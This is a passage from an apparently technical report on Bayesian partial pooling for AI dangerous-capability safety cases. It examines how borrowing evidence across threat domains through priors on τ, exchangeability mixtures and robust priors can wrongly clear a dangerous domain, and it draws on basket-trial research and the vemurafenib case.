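| Uniform | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6% |

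A prior on τ with a scale of 0.5 allows every value from zero upwards, and the agreement between the four studies then moves most of the probability below 0.2. D therefore passes under this prior, although it fails when τ is fixed at 0.5. There is still about one chance in six that τ is above 0.37, where D would fail.

The half-normal and half-Cauchy priors with scale 0.5 give almost identical bounds, because the data are just strong enough to rule out the extreme values in the half-Cauchy's tail. The scale matters more. Increasing it from 0.2 to 1.0 raises the bound for D from 2.1 to 2.9, just under the threshold, and the uniform prior puts both domains over the threshold. A developer could clear D with any of the half-normal priors, but a reviewer should notice that the widest leaves little margin. Röver and colleagues recommend specifying the prior in advance, which stops an analyst from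 trying several scales and keeping the one that clears the domain. If experts can't agree on a scale, there are methods for choosing a deliberately conservative bound.

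## Letting a domain stand apart from the others

Whatever the prior for τ, the hierarchical model assumes that every domain comes from one common distribution. If one domain is unlike the rest, the model can respond only by raising its estimate of τ, which weakens the borrowing for all of them. Statisticians who design basket trials have developed models that can weaken borrowing only for the domain that differs. These models use partial exchangeability, which means that each domain may either belong to the common distribution or stand apart from it, and the analysis weights the two possibilities by their probabilities.

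### The exchangeable/non-exchangeable mixture

The best-known version comes from Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, who worried that the standard model borrows too much for extreme groups. Let θⱼ be domain j's true log risk ratio at the proxy score of interest. The model is

- θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability πⱼ;
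- θⱼ ~ Normal(mⱼ, vⱼ) with probability 1 − πⱼ.

The first line is the hierarchical model as before. The second is a wide prior for domain j alone, with a mean and variance that the analyst fixes in advance. The model reduces to ordinary partial pooling if every πⱼ is 1 and to no pooling if every πⱼ is 0.

The analyst now has three more numbers to justify for each domain, and Neuenschwander and colleagues concede that the priors are more demanding. Wojciekowski's software guide, *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, gives their own choices. For a sarcoma trial with ten subtypes, the smallest with two patients, they put half of each subtype's prior weight on standing apart. For a trial with four groups, they used two common distributions, with means expected near response rates of 10% and 30%. Each distribution got a quarter of the weight, and standing apart got the other half.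 A group could therefore be pooled with poor responders, with good responders, or with neither.

A weight of one half is usually a convention. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) recommends it because there is often little or no information about whether a group belongs. Putting a prior on πⱼ and estimating it from the data doesn't help. *WOW* (2025) proves that, in a mixture of this kind, only the mean of that prior affects the estimate of θ, so a uniform prior on the weight gives the same answer as fixing it at 0.5. The data provide little information about πⱼ because it is the probability of a single yes-or-no event, whether the domain belongs, which nobody observes directly.

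### How the posterior weight is formed

The data update the weight by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds of belonging = prior odds × (density of the result if the domain belongs) / (density of the result if it stands apart).

In the worked example with five domains, domain D's only study found a log risk ratio of 0.90 (a 2.5-fold uplift) with a standard error of 0.60. If A, B and C certainly belong together and τ is 0.2, their weighted mean is 0.293 (a 1.3-fold uplift), and the variance of that mean is 0.033. D's stand-alone prior has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, which puts 95% of the probability on risk ratios between 0.19 and 9.5. The prior probability that D belongs with the other three is 0.5.

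If D belongs, its result should scatter around 0.293 with a variance of 0.033 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.433, which combines the error in the mean, the real differences between domains and the sampling error. If D stands apart, the variance is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. The observed result is 0.607 above the mean. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the two densities are

- if D belongs, exp(−0.607² / (2 × 0.433)) / √0.433 = 0.99;
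- if D stands apart, exp(−0.607² / (2 × 1.36)) / √1.36 = 0.75.

Their ratio is 1.33, so the weight on belonging rises from 50% to 57%. It rises even though D's study found a much larger uplift than the others, because the gap of 0.607 is less than one standard deviation of the chance variation expected from such a small study if D belonged. The stand-alone prior also spreads its probability over many extreme results that didn't occur. The weight would fall below 50% only if the study had found an uplift above 3.1-fold, and below 10% only if it had found nearly a ninefold uplift.

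Widening the stand-alone prior to make it less committal makes matters worse, because it raises the weight on belonging. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the same result gives a 91% weight on belonging, and with 100 it gives 99%. As the standard deviation grows without limit, the weight approaches 100% whatever the domain's study found. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) shows that a very wide component keeps a high weight on the outside evidence even when that evidence conflicts moderately with the trial's own data.

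Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, argue that the weight and the width have to be chosen together. They would ask an expert how far a result would have to be from the outside evidence to leave them evenly split on whether that evidence is relevant. Call this distance d, and let V be the variance of the result if the domain belongs. Let R be the standard deviation of the result if the domain stands apart, divided by its standard deviation if it belongs. For a very wide stand-alone prior, the prior odds of belonging should be

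exp(d² / 2V) / R.

The paper's printed formula multiplies by R, but its table of equivalent settings requires dividing by R. Suppose an expert would be evenly split on whether D belongs with the other domains if D's study found twice their average uplift. With a stand-alone standard deviation of 10, the prior weight on belonging should then be about 10%, and D's actual result raises it to 53%. The expert's answer is much easier to defend than a bare "50%" because it refers to a result that someone could observe.

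### Other ways to weaken the pull

A robust mixture prior applies the same formula to a single target, so it suits a safety case about one domain. The analyst condenses all the outside evidence into one prior for that domain, then mixes it with a vague component. Weru and colleagues found that such a prior is most misleading when the outside evidence disagrees moderately with the domain's own data, because it is then wrong but not wrong enough to be discarded. The posterior can also have two peaks, one near the outside evidence and one near the domain's own data. Weru and colleagues take strong peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict. The posterior mean may then lie between the peaks, at a value neither source supports, so an upper bound is a safer summary.

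Another option is to replace the normal distribution of domains with a heavier-tailed one, such as a t-distribution. A normal distribution makes a distant domain almost impossible, so it pulls every estimate toward the common mean by the same fraction. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for the occasional distant domain, so it pulls extreme results in less. If we treat the common mean as known, with τ = 0.2, the normal model turns D's 2.5-fold result into an estimate of 1.4, and a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale gives 1.5. If D's study had found a tenfold uplift, the normal model would give 1.6 and the t-distribution 2.8. When Weru and colleagues used this t-distribution as the vague component, it removed most of the error under extreme disagreement but slightly increased the error under moderate disagreement.

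Clustering methods let several domains form a group separate from the others. Chemical and radiological misuse might resemble each other but not cyber, for example, and a model that allows only one group plus isolated domains can't represent that. *Bayesian Interim Analysis in Basket Trials* (Huang, Chu and Lu, 2023) describes models that infer both the number of clusters and their members from the data, and notes that choosing the number is a common difficulty. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that multisource exchangeability models average over the possible ways that sources could belong together. Four domains can be grouped in 15 ways and five in 52. With one anchor in each domain, there are far more groupings than data points, so the prior over groupings largely determines the result.

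Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, think the mixture's posterior weight responds too little to real differences, and propose setting the prior weight from the data. If a group's response rate differs from every other group's by more than a cut-off, its weight is zero. Each remaining group's weight is one minus its average Hellinger distance from the others, which measures how different two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1.

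The proposal works less well when the anchor studies differ greatly in size, because the distance also depends on precision. Two domains with identical estimates but standard errors of 0.2 and 0.6 are 0.47 apart. With its actual result, D is 0.62 from A, so most of that distance comes from D's small sample rather than its worrying result.

### Slopes across classes of cancer drug

Papanikos and colleagues also applied the mixture to the proxy-outcome slopes of their cancer drug classes, and compared it with the full hierarchical model and with a separate analysis of each class. The intercepts always come from a common distribution, but each class's slope comes either from the common distribution of slopes or from its own vague prior. At each step of the computation, the program assigns each slope to one of these two sources. A class's posterior weight is the share of steps in which its slope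 is assigned to the common distribution.

Their simulations covered nine scenarios, with 1,000 replications of each. When the five classes had similar slopes, the mixture narrowed the intervals by 28% to 47%, almost as much as the full hierarchical model did. In three other scenarios, one class had a slope of 0.60 and the rest had slopes between 1.55 and 1.70. The errors in this table are averages over all five classes.

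| Studies per class | Error, separate analyses | Error, full hierarchical model | Error, mixture | Weight on the odd class belonging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4 in the odd class, 6 to 10 in the others | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

When the odd class had only four studies, the full hierarchical model did worse than no pooling, and the mixture did slightly better than either. But the mixture put a weight of 0.80 on the odd class belonging with the others, although that class's true slope was less than half that of any other. The remaining classes had weights of about 0.97, so the odd one stood out a little, but an analyst who saw only the 0.80 would probably take it as reassurance that the class belonged.

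Strangely, the weight was higher with 16 studies than with 8, and Papanikos and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the model can accommodate an outlier either by setting it apart or by widening the common distribution until it fits, and more data sometimes favour widening.

The last three scenarios included both good classes, in which the proxy predicted the outcome well, and bad ones, in which it didn't. A good class with only four studies passed all three of Daniels and Hughes's criteria in 80% of simulations under the mixture model, but in only 6% when analysed alone. The bad classes passed in at most 7%. This is the paper's best evidence for borrowing, but every bad class had at least eight studies, so the simulations don't show how often a bad class with two or three would pass.

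Papanikos and colleagues then analysed 35 trials in advanced colorectal cancer. The proxy was a drug's effect on tumour response (whether tumours shrink), and the outcome was its effect on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). A negative slope means drugs that shrink more tumours also delay progression more. Anti-EGFR drugs block a receptor that helps tumours grow, and anti-angiogenic drugs stop tumours from growing blood vessels.

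| Class | Trials | Slope from a separate analysis | Slope from the full hierarchical model | Slope from the mixture | Weight on belonging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 17 | −0.261 (−0.402 to −0.097) | −0.267 (−0.406 to −0.111) | −0.266 (−0.404 to −0.109) | 0.944 |
| Anti-EGFR | 8 | −0.140 (−0.366 to 0.019) | −0.187 (−0.421 to −0.027) | −0.184 (−0.418 to −0.026) | 0.950 |
| Anti-angiogenic | 10 | −0.786 (−1.197 to −0.455) | −0.674 (−1.060 to −0.271) | −0.686 (−1.075 to −0.280) | 0.929 |

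On its own data, the anti-EGFR class fails the test for a non-zero slope because its interval includes zero. It passes under both kinds of borrowing. Pooling moved the interval towards the other classes, just far enough to exclude zero, but did not narrow it (the width was 0.385 before pooling and 0.394 after). A reader who saw only the pooled result would conclude that the proxy works for anti-EGFR drugs and would not know that this conclusion depended on trials of other drugs.

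The borrowed conclusion may still be right. Papanikos and colleagues predicted each trial's result from the rest, and in the anti-EGFR class the full hierarchical model cut the typical error from 0.132 to 0.112. Later evidence is mixed. Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied the same mixture model to more trials in *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*. Tumour response predicted progression better for anti-EGFR drugs combined with chemotherapy than across all treatments. But the intercept's interval excluded zero, so tumour response failed a different criterion. The other classes had too few trials to conclude much.

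The anti-angiogenic class fared worse. Its typical prediction error rose from 0.145 to 0.206 under the full hierarchical model, and the mixture didn't reduce it. The mixture gave the class a weight of 0.929 on belonging with the others, although its slope interval didn't overlap with chemotherapy's when the classes were analysed separately. Papanikos and colleagues suspect that the intercepts partly caused this, because their mixture could exempt a slope from pooling but not an intercept. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* describes a four-component mixture that removes this restriction for a pair of parameters, so that both, either or neither can be pooled. Using it for threat domains would require justifying three free prior weights per domain instead of one.

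The same paper also tested progression-free survival as a proxy for overall survival. The anti-EGFR class had nine trials in that analysis, and the interval for its slope ran from −0.544 to 1.031. The weight on the class belonging with the others still rose from 0.5 to 0.965. Such a wide interval is little evidence that the class resembles the others, but it is compatible with resemblance, and that is enough to push the weight close to 1 when the alternative is very vague.

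With only three classes, the program also sometimes left a single class in the common distribution, with no other class to borrow information from. This happened in 0.5% of steps and did no harm, but an analyst with three threat domains should check for it.

### What one or two anchors can reveal

The cancer classes had at least eight trials each. To see how much a mixture could detect with only one or two anchors, suppose that D's true uplift is threefold, while the other domains average 1.3. The prior weight on D belonging with the others is 0.5, the stand-alone standard deviation is 1, and every study of D has a standard error of 0.60.

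| Studies of D | Chance that the weight on belonging falls below 50% | Chance that it falls below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 4% |
| 2 | 59% | 9% |
| 10 | 93% | 31% |

With one study, the analyst is slightly more likely than not to become more confident that D belongs, even though it doesn't. This is because sampling error adds 0.36 to the variance of the result whether D belongs or stands apart. When sampling error is large, both possibilities predict much the same range of results, so no likely result can distinguish them. Even a study that agreed perfectly with the other domains would raise the weight on D belonging only from 50% to 64%.

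The data are even less informative for a mixture on slopes, like that of Papanikos and colleagues. If a domain has no anchor, or only one at the zero of the proxy scale, the data provide no information about its slope, so the mixture weight stays where the analyst set it.

In a domain with few studies, the posterior weight mostly reflects two assumptions, the prior weight and the width of the stand-alone prior. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) acknowledges that choosing weights may require expert judgement. This is a reason to set πⱼ separately for each domain, on grounds that a reviewer can examine. For instance, cyber deserves a lower prior weight on belonging than chemical misuse does, because an AI agent can carry out a cyber attack itself. If a report gives the posterior weight without the prior weight, readers can't see how little the data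 contributed.

### When the mixture still limits the damage

Defenders of the mixture can reply that it doesn't need to identify the outlier, because the upper bound allows for a domain standing apart as long as that possibility keeps some weight. This is largely correct for D. The full hierarchical model with τ = 0.2 put the upper bound on D's risk ratio at 2.2, below the harm threshold of 3. With equal prior weights, the mixture puts it at 3.9, and the chance that D exceeds the threshold rises from 0.2% to about 11%. D is therefore no longer cleared, even though the mixture gives it a slightly better than even chance of belonging with the other domains.

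The protection depends heavily on the prior weight. The last column of this table gives the chance that the developer would clear D based on a single study if D's true uplift were exactly threefold.

| Prior weight on belonging | Weight after D's study | Upper bound for D | Chance of clearing D if its true uplift is threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full hierarchical model) | 100% | 2.2 | over 99% |
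| 90% | 92% | 2.4 | 59% |
| 50% | 57% | 3.9 | 20% |
| 0% (stand-alone prior only) | 0% | 4.9 | 8% |

Splitting the weight evenly between D belonging with the other domains and D standing apart prevents most of the false clearances that the full hierarchical model would cause. Putting 90% of the weight on belonging prevents fewer than half of them. The errors that remain with an even split come from studies that found a small uplift in D by chance. If the study had found only a 1.3-fold uplift, the upper bound from that study alone would be 3.6, too high to clear D. The mixture would still clear D, because the weight on belonging would make the interval too narrow. The mixture is therefore better at preserving a high estimate from a study of D than at correcting one that is too low by chance.

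A very wide stand-alone prior also removes much of the protection. With a standard deviation of 10 and the same even split, the chance of clearing D when its true uplift is threefold rises from 20% to 44%.

Weru and colleagues mention a way to show this dependence, which other statisticians used when extending a drug's results from adults to adolescents. The analyst finds the smallest prior weight at which the conclusion holds and asks whether it is reasonable, rather than defending a single weight. In this example, D is cleared only if the prior weight on belonging is at least about 75%. A reviewer can then ask what evidence makes D three times as likely to belong as not.

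A cap on borrowing is simpler because the analyst wouldn't need to choose a weight or a stand-alone prior. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) limits the outside evidence so that it never counts for more than the group's own data. If D's study and the outside evidence counted equally, the estimate for D would be 1.8 and its upper bound 3.7, close to what the mixture gives with an even split.

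Under such a cap, domain E could borrow nothing and would get no estimate, because it has no study of its own. The mixture does give E an upper bound (4.8 with an even split), but that bound comes almost entirely from the stand-alone prior. Halving that prior's standard deviation to 0.5 would lower the bound to about 2.5 and clear E without any new data.

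## Testing what happens when the assumed similarity is false

Every model described so far assumes something about how alike the domains are, and there are too few anchor studies to check it. But an analyst can test what would happen if the assumption were false by simulating scenarios in which one domain is more dangerous than the rest, running the planned analysis on the simulated results, and counting its mistakes. Statisticians who run basket trials do this routinely, as *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* describes. The simulations have to be done before anyone looks at the real result, because an analyst who already knows it can choose scenarios that make it look reliable.

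### Setting up the simulation

1. Write down the whole analysis, including the model, the prior for τ, the harm threshold and the rule for clearing a domain.
2. Choose a set of worlds, each with a true uplift for every domain. The set should include one world where all the domains are safe, one where all are dangerous, and one for each domain in which it alone is dangerous.
3. In each world, draw an invented result for every study from a normal distribution. Its mean is the domain's true value, and its standard deviation is the standard error that the real study has or is expected to have.
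4. Run the planned analysis on the invented results and record which domains it clears. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Count how often the analysis clears a dangerous domain (false clearance) and how often it clears a safe one (correct clearance).

With 1,000 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and with 5,000 runs it is 0.7.

The most important simulations are those in which only one domain is dangerous. When every domain is dangerous, borrowing does little harm, because alarming results in the other domains make each one look more dangerous. In the simulations of *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, all the methods had similarly low false positive rates when the drug helped nobody, whether or not they borrowed. A developer who simulated only that kind of case would report a reassuring error rate without having tested how often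 the model misses a single dangerous domain among safe ones.

### Domain D at different borrowing strengths

In the worked example, domains A, B and C have estimated uplifts of 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold, and the harm threshold is threefold. Suppose those three studies are finished and D's single study, with a standard error of 0.60 on the log scale, is still to come. The analyst can then vary only D's result.

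Only D's result is missing, so the calculation can be done by hand. Let y be the log risk ratio that D's study will find. At τ = 0.2, the estimate for D will be 0.243 + 0.169·y, with a standard deviation of 0.247. The multiplier is larger than 0.1, the weight on D's own study, because D's result also shifts the common mean. The upper bound is 1.645 standard deviations above the estimate, at 0.650 + 0.169·y. It stays below the threshold of 1.10 as long as y is below 2.65, a risk ratio of 14. The developer will therefore clear D unless people in its study do more than 14 times as well with the AI model as without it.

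If D's true uplift is fourfold, the study's result will scatter around 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.60. The cut-off of 2.65 is 2.1 standard deviations above that, so 98% of possible studies would lead to clearance. The same steps give the other rows of this table, except that the second row averages over τ instead of fixing it.

| Analysis | Clears D if its study finds less than | Clears D if the true uplift is fourfold (false clearance) | Clears D if the true uplift is 1.3-fold (correct clearance) |
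|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.2 | 14-fold | 98% | almost always |
| Half-normal prior on τ, scale 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 37% | 94% |
| τ = 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 7% | 66% |
| No pooling | 1.1-fold | 2% | 40% |

Without pooling, the developer would rarely clear a dangerous D but would also fail to clear a safe one 60% of the time. Pooling with τ = 0.5 raises correct clearances by 26 points and false ones by about 5, a tradeoff many people would accept. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises correct clearances by another 34 points but false ones by 91. The false clearance rate is already 15% at τ = 0.4 and 44% at τ = 0.3.

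With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 on τ, which reasonably describes what experts might believe, the developer would clear a fourfold D more than a third of the time. A, B and C agree so closely that the model puts most of its weight on small values of τ. Their agreement is real evidence about those three, but only D's own study can show that D is different, and that study is small.

All four analyses clear D if its result is below a cut-off, and borrowing only moves the cut-off. An analyst could get the same verdicts without pooling as with pooling at τ = 0.5 by using an 84% upper bound instead of the 95% one. At τ = 0.2, borrowing reverses the burden of proof, because D is cleared unless its own study shows with 99.5% confidence that the uplift exceeds threefold.

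So borrowing gives the developer a reason to expect D to be safe, which is only as good as the argument that D resembles the other domains. It doesn't make D's study better at telling a safe domain from a dangerous one, but a second study of D would make the test better at that. With two studies like the planned one and no pooling, the developer would correctly clear a 1.3-fold D 63% of the time, nearly as often as with pooling at τ = 0.5, and would wrongly clear a fourfold D only 1% of the time.

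### Why the average can improve while one domain gets worse

Partial pooling can fail badly in the domain that matters even when it makes estimates more accurate on average, a benefit its advocates often cite. In this example, five domains have one study each, all with a standard error of 0.60. The true uplift is 1.3-fold in four domains and fourfold in the fifth. This time all five results vary from run to run, and the analyst uses τ = 0.2.

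| | Average squared error without pooling | Average squared error with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four safe domains | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| The dangerous domain | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| All five | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Pooling cuts the overall error by a third because it improves the estimates in four of the five domains. But the squared error in the dangerous domain doubles, and the typical estimate there is 1.8-fold when the true value is fourfold. The developer would clear that domain in about half of the runs, compared with 2% without pooling.

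Even when borrowing makes the estimate for the dangerous domain more accurate, it can make wrongly clearing that domain more likely. Suppose D's true uplift is exactly threefold in the version with A, B and C fixed. At τ = 0.5, borrowing reduces the typical error in D's estimate from 0.60 to 0.50, but raises the chance of clearing D from 5% to 16%. An unpooled estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whereas the pooled estimates centre on a twofold uplift, so most of them are too low. Measures such as mean squared error count both directions equally, so a safety case shouldn't use them to justify borrowing.

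### The dispute over basket trials

Cancer statisticians have argued about the same trade-off for two decades. Their false positives correspond to false clearances. In both cases, good results in other groups produce a favourable verdict that the group's own data don't support. Power, the chance of detecting a drug that works, corresponds to the rate of correct clearances. A single dangerous domain corresponds to a cancer that doesn't respond to a drug that works against all the others.

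The stakes differ, though. These are phase II trials, which are used to decide whether to test a drug in a larger trial, so a later study can catch a false positive. When an AI model is falsely cleared, people start using it, and no comparable later study is required.

Thall, Wathen and colleagues (2003), in *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, designed a trial of imatinib for ten subtypes of sarcoma, five common and five rare. The trial would stop treating a subtype once the probability that its response rate was at least 30% fell below 0.5%. They set the borrowing strength by asking how much a result in one subtype should count in the others. Two responses among six patients in one subtype would raise the probability of a response rate of at least 30% from 45% to 52.5% in that subtype, but only to 47% in another.

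In simulations where the drug failed in all ten subtypes, the design stopped each common subtype early 77% of the time, compared with 67% when the subtypes were independent. Borrowing also reduced wrongful stops when several subtypes responded. The trial wrongly stopped a responding common subtype in 9.6% of runs when it was the only one that responded, and in 4.3% when all five common subtypes responded.

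In the same simulations, the chance of stopping a common subtype that didn't respond fell from 78% to 67% as the number of common subtypes that did respond rose from none to four. This drop suggests that pooling can do harm when subtypes differ. Even 67% is no worse than when the subtypes are treated as independent, but the five rare subtypes never responded in these runs, so failures always outnumbered successes.

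A second trial in the same paper is closer to the case of one dangerous domain. It tested a drug regimen in three groups of patients about to have bone marrow transplants. For patients with leukaemia in remission, the design stopped the regimen early in 58% of runs when it failed in every group, but in only 27% when it failed in theirs and worked in the other two. Patients in relapse joined the trial twice as fast, so there was more data on them and the other groups' results had less effect on whether the regimen was stopped. Their rate of early stopping fell only from 89% to 80%.

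*Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (Berry, Broglio and colleagues, 2013) compared three designs for a trial with four groups. The conventional designs had about a 90% chance of detecting a drug that worked. With a hierarchical model, the chance rose to at least 98% in every group if the drug worked in all of them. If it worked in none, the trial needed four to seven fewer patients per group. But if it worked in only one, the chance of finding that group fell to 65%. Berry and colleagues also warned that borrowing information across groups could raise the false positive rate when the drug worked in some groups and not in others.

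That warning is central to the case against borrowing. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, simulated hierarchical models of the kind already proposed and concluded that they did not work well, because the outcomes contain too little information to show whether borrowing is appropriate. According to Chu and Yuan, this held for trials with ten or fewer groups, and the models substantially raised the false positive rate. Freidlin and Korn considered simple pooling useful when there is a strong scientific reason to expect the drug to work equally well in every group, so the argument for similarity has to come from outside the trial.

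Chu and Yuan confirmed the problem and proposed a remedy. They simulated a trial of a drug in four cancers, with up to 30 patients in each. A 20% response rate meant the drug had failed, and 35% meant it was promising. They ran 5,000 trials in each of 33 scenarios and adjusted every method to give 10% false positives when the drug failed in all four cancers.

| Scenario and outcome | Separate analyses | Hierarchical model, inverse-gamma prior | Hierarchical model, half-normal prior | Calibrated model |
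|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% response in all four: success detected in each | 72% | 97% | 95% | 81% |
| 20% in one, 45% in the others: false positive in the odd one | 10% | 55% | 49% | 12% |
| 20% in one, 30% in the others: false positive in the odd one | 10% | 52% | 36% | 20% |

Both hierarchical models had the intended 10% error rate in the scenario used to set it, but three to five times that rate when one cancer was the exception. Anyone who quotes a false clearance rate in a safety case therefore has to state the scenario in which it applies. Chu and Yuan also compared the posterior distributions for the between-group variance when the drug worked in all four cancers and when it worked in only two. The two distributions were almost identical, so the model couldn't detect whether borrowing was appropriate.

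To set up the chi-squared rule in their calibrated model, the analyst first simulates trials in which the drug works in every group and finds the median of the statistic. The analyst then does the same for trials in which the drug fails in one, two or three groups, and takes the smallest of those three medians. The rule sets the between-group variance to 1 at the median from the first set of trials, which permits borrowing, and to 80 at the smallest median from the second set, which practically rules it out.

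With this trial's settings, the variance goes from 1 to 80 as the statistic rises from about 2.4 to 4.6. Four identical groups would exceed 4.6 by chance about one time in five, so the rule often turns borrowing off when borrowing would help. That helps explain why the calibrated model gains only 9 points of power over separate analyses, compared with 25 for the ordinary hierarchical model. The calibrated model is also weaker against moderate differences, as the last row shows, because its calibration covers only complete failures and full successes.

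In *Variance prior specification for a basket trial design using Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, Cunanan, Iasonos and colleagues (2017) traced much of the disagreement to the prior. They simulated five groups of at most 20 patients each, with a drug response rate of either 15% or 45% in each group. The next table shows the results when the drug failed in one group.

| Prior mean for the between-group variance | False positive in the group where the drug fails | Success detected in each of the others |
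|---|---|---|
| 0.1, held strongly | 100% | 100% |
| 1, held loosely | 11% | 96% |
| 10, held strongly | 2% | 87% |

With the first prior, the trial produced a false positive every time in the group where the drug did not work. The middle prior raised both power and the error rate by 9 percentage points, which could be worthwhile in a phase II trial. Cunanan and colleagues conclude that no prior can be non-informative with so few groups. They recommend a prior that keeps most of its probability away from zero, such as a uniform prior on the standard deviation with an upper limit above 1.

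The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Thall and Berry found gains mainly where groups responded alike, and Freidlin and Korn found errors where groups responded differently. *An efficient basket trial design* (2017) likewise concludes that no strategy is best in every case, because the result depends on how many cancers respond. The two sides still disagree about which case to expect. There is even less evidence on this for AI models, because a safety case will usually have fewer threat domains than these trials have cancers, and only one or two studies in each.

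### A shared mechanism that did not transfer

The drug vemurafenib is a good test of arguments from mechanism. It blocks a mutated version of the BRAF protein that drives several cancers. In a trial of 675 patients with advanced melanoma and this mutation, more than 48% responded to vemurafenib, against 5% to the older drug dacarbazine, according to *Advances in Personalized Targeted Treatment of Metastatic Melanoma and Non-Invasive Tumor Monitoring*. Some colorectal cancers have the same mutation, so there was a specific biological reason to expect the drug to work in them too.

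Vemurafenib had little effect on colorectal cancer. Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015), in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib*, treated 21 patients with the disease, and only one had a partial response, according to *BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer*. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, gave the drug to 122 people with various cancers in a basket trial. According to *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*, 42% of the lung cancer group in that trial responded, but none of the colorectal patients who took vemurafenib alone did.

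*Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) explains the difference. When vemurafenib blocks BRAF in colon cancer cells, a second growth signal, from a receptor called EGFR, rapidly switches on and keeps the cells dividing. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, and they also became resistant when the researchers added EGFR to them.

Complete pooling would have hidden these differences between cancers. *Frequentist Identification of Effective Baskets via the Generalized Information Criteria* reports a pooled response rate for six groups in the basket trial that is 6.4 percentage points above the 15% rate that counted as inactive, with an interval from 1.7 points below that rate to 14.6 points above it. This average does not describe the response of either the lung or the colorectal cancers.

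Partial pooling could also have misled. Suppose an analyst had used the melanoma and lung results to expect a response rate of about 45% in colorectal cancer, with τ = 0.5 on the log odds scale. Before any colorectal data, the 95% range would have been 23% to 69%. After one response in 21 patients, the estimate would still be 23%, and the probability that the true rate exceeded 15% would be about 93%. Using the colorectal data alone, with a uniform prior on the response rate, that probability is 14%. A model that could raise τ would borrow less from the melanoma and lung results after such a surprising result. But without a colorectal trial, the melanoma and lung data would not have led to a higher τ.

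The argument for transfer was correct about the shared mutation but wrong about what else was present in the new setting. An argument for pooling threat domains can fail in the same way. An AI model may supply the technical knowledge needed in two domains equally well, but a barrier that keeps uplift low in one, such as the need for hands-on laboratory skill, may be missing in the other. An analyst who argues from a common mechanism should therefore list the barriers that limit uplift in each studied domain and check whether the new domain has them.

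Knowing why colorectal cancer was an exception didn't immediately lead to an effective treatment either. The EGFR finding suggested adding cetuximab, a drug that blocks the receptor, and the combination with vemurafenib had worked well in the laboratory. But in the basket trial, only one of the 27 colorectal patients who received both drugs (4%) responded.

### Choosing the borrowing strength from the cost of each error

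Simulated error rates don't determine how much to borrow until someone states how bad each error is. Cunanan and colleagues suggest using a formal utility function to choose the prior, and a simple version is enough for domain D. Let p be the probability that D is dangerous, F the false clearance rate and T the correct clearance rate. Let R be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of needlessly restricting a safe domain. The expected cost, measured in needless restrictions, is

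p·F·R + (1 − p)·(1 − T).

Suppose D has a 10% chance of being a fourfold domain and a 90% chance of being a 1.3-fold domain. The error rates in the first table then give these costs.

| Analysis | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| Half-normal prior on τ, scale 0.5 | **0.13** | 0.42 | 3.7 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.32 | **0.38** | 1.0 |
| No pooling | 0.54 | 0.56 | **0.71** |

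The half-normal prior is the best choice if a false clearance is only twice as bad as a needless restriction, τ = 0.5 if it is ten times as bad, and no pooling if it is a hundred times as bad. No pooling becomes better than τ = 0.5 when a false clearance is more than about 42 times as bad. Setting τ to 0.2 would be best only if a false clearance were slightly less bad than a needless restriction, which is implausible for a biological weapon.

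The probability p matters as much as R. If D had only a 1% chance of being dangerous, every switching point would be 11 times higher, and τ = 0.5 would narrowly be the best choice at a ratio of 100. Estimating p from the other domains would assume the similarity in question, so p has to come from an argument about D itself. The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose R, because it bears the burden of needless restrictions while other people bear most of the harm from a false clearance.

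Some Bayesians would object to this whole procedure because they think τ expresses a belief about the domains, and that the clearance rule is the place to account for how bad each error is. An analyst who trusts the model should clear D whenever the probability of danger is below 1/(1 + R), so the 5% rule already implies that a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* quotes a related view, that strict control of false positives makes less sense when earlier data make the feared situation unlikely.

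Both points are sound if the prior is right, but a stricter clearance rule can't make up for a τ that is too small. With R = 100, the rule would require a probability of danger below 1%, yet at τ = 0.2 the developer would still clear a fourfold D 67% of the time. It is therefore better to set τ from what experts believe, simulate the exceptions they consider plausible, and borrow less if the resulting false clearances would do too much harm.

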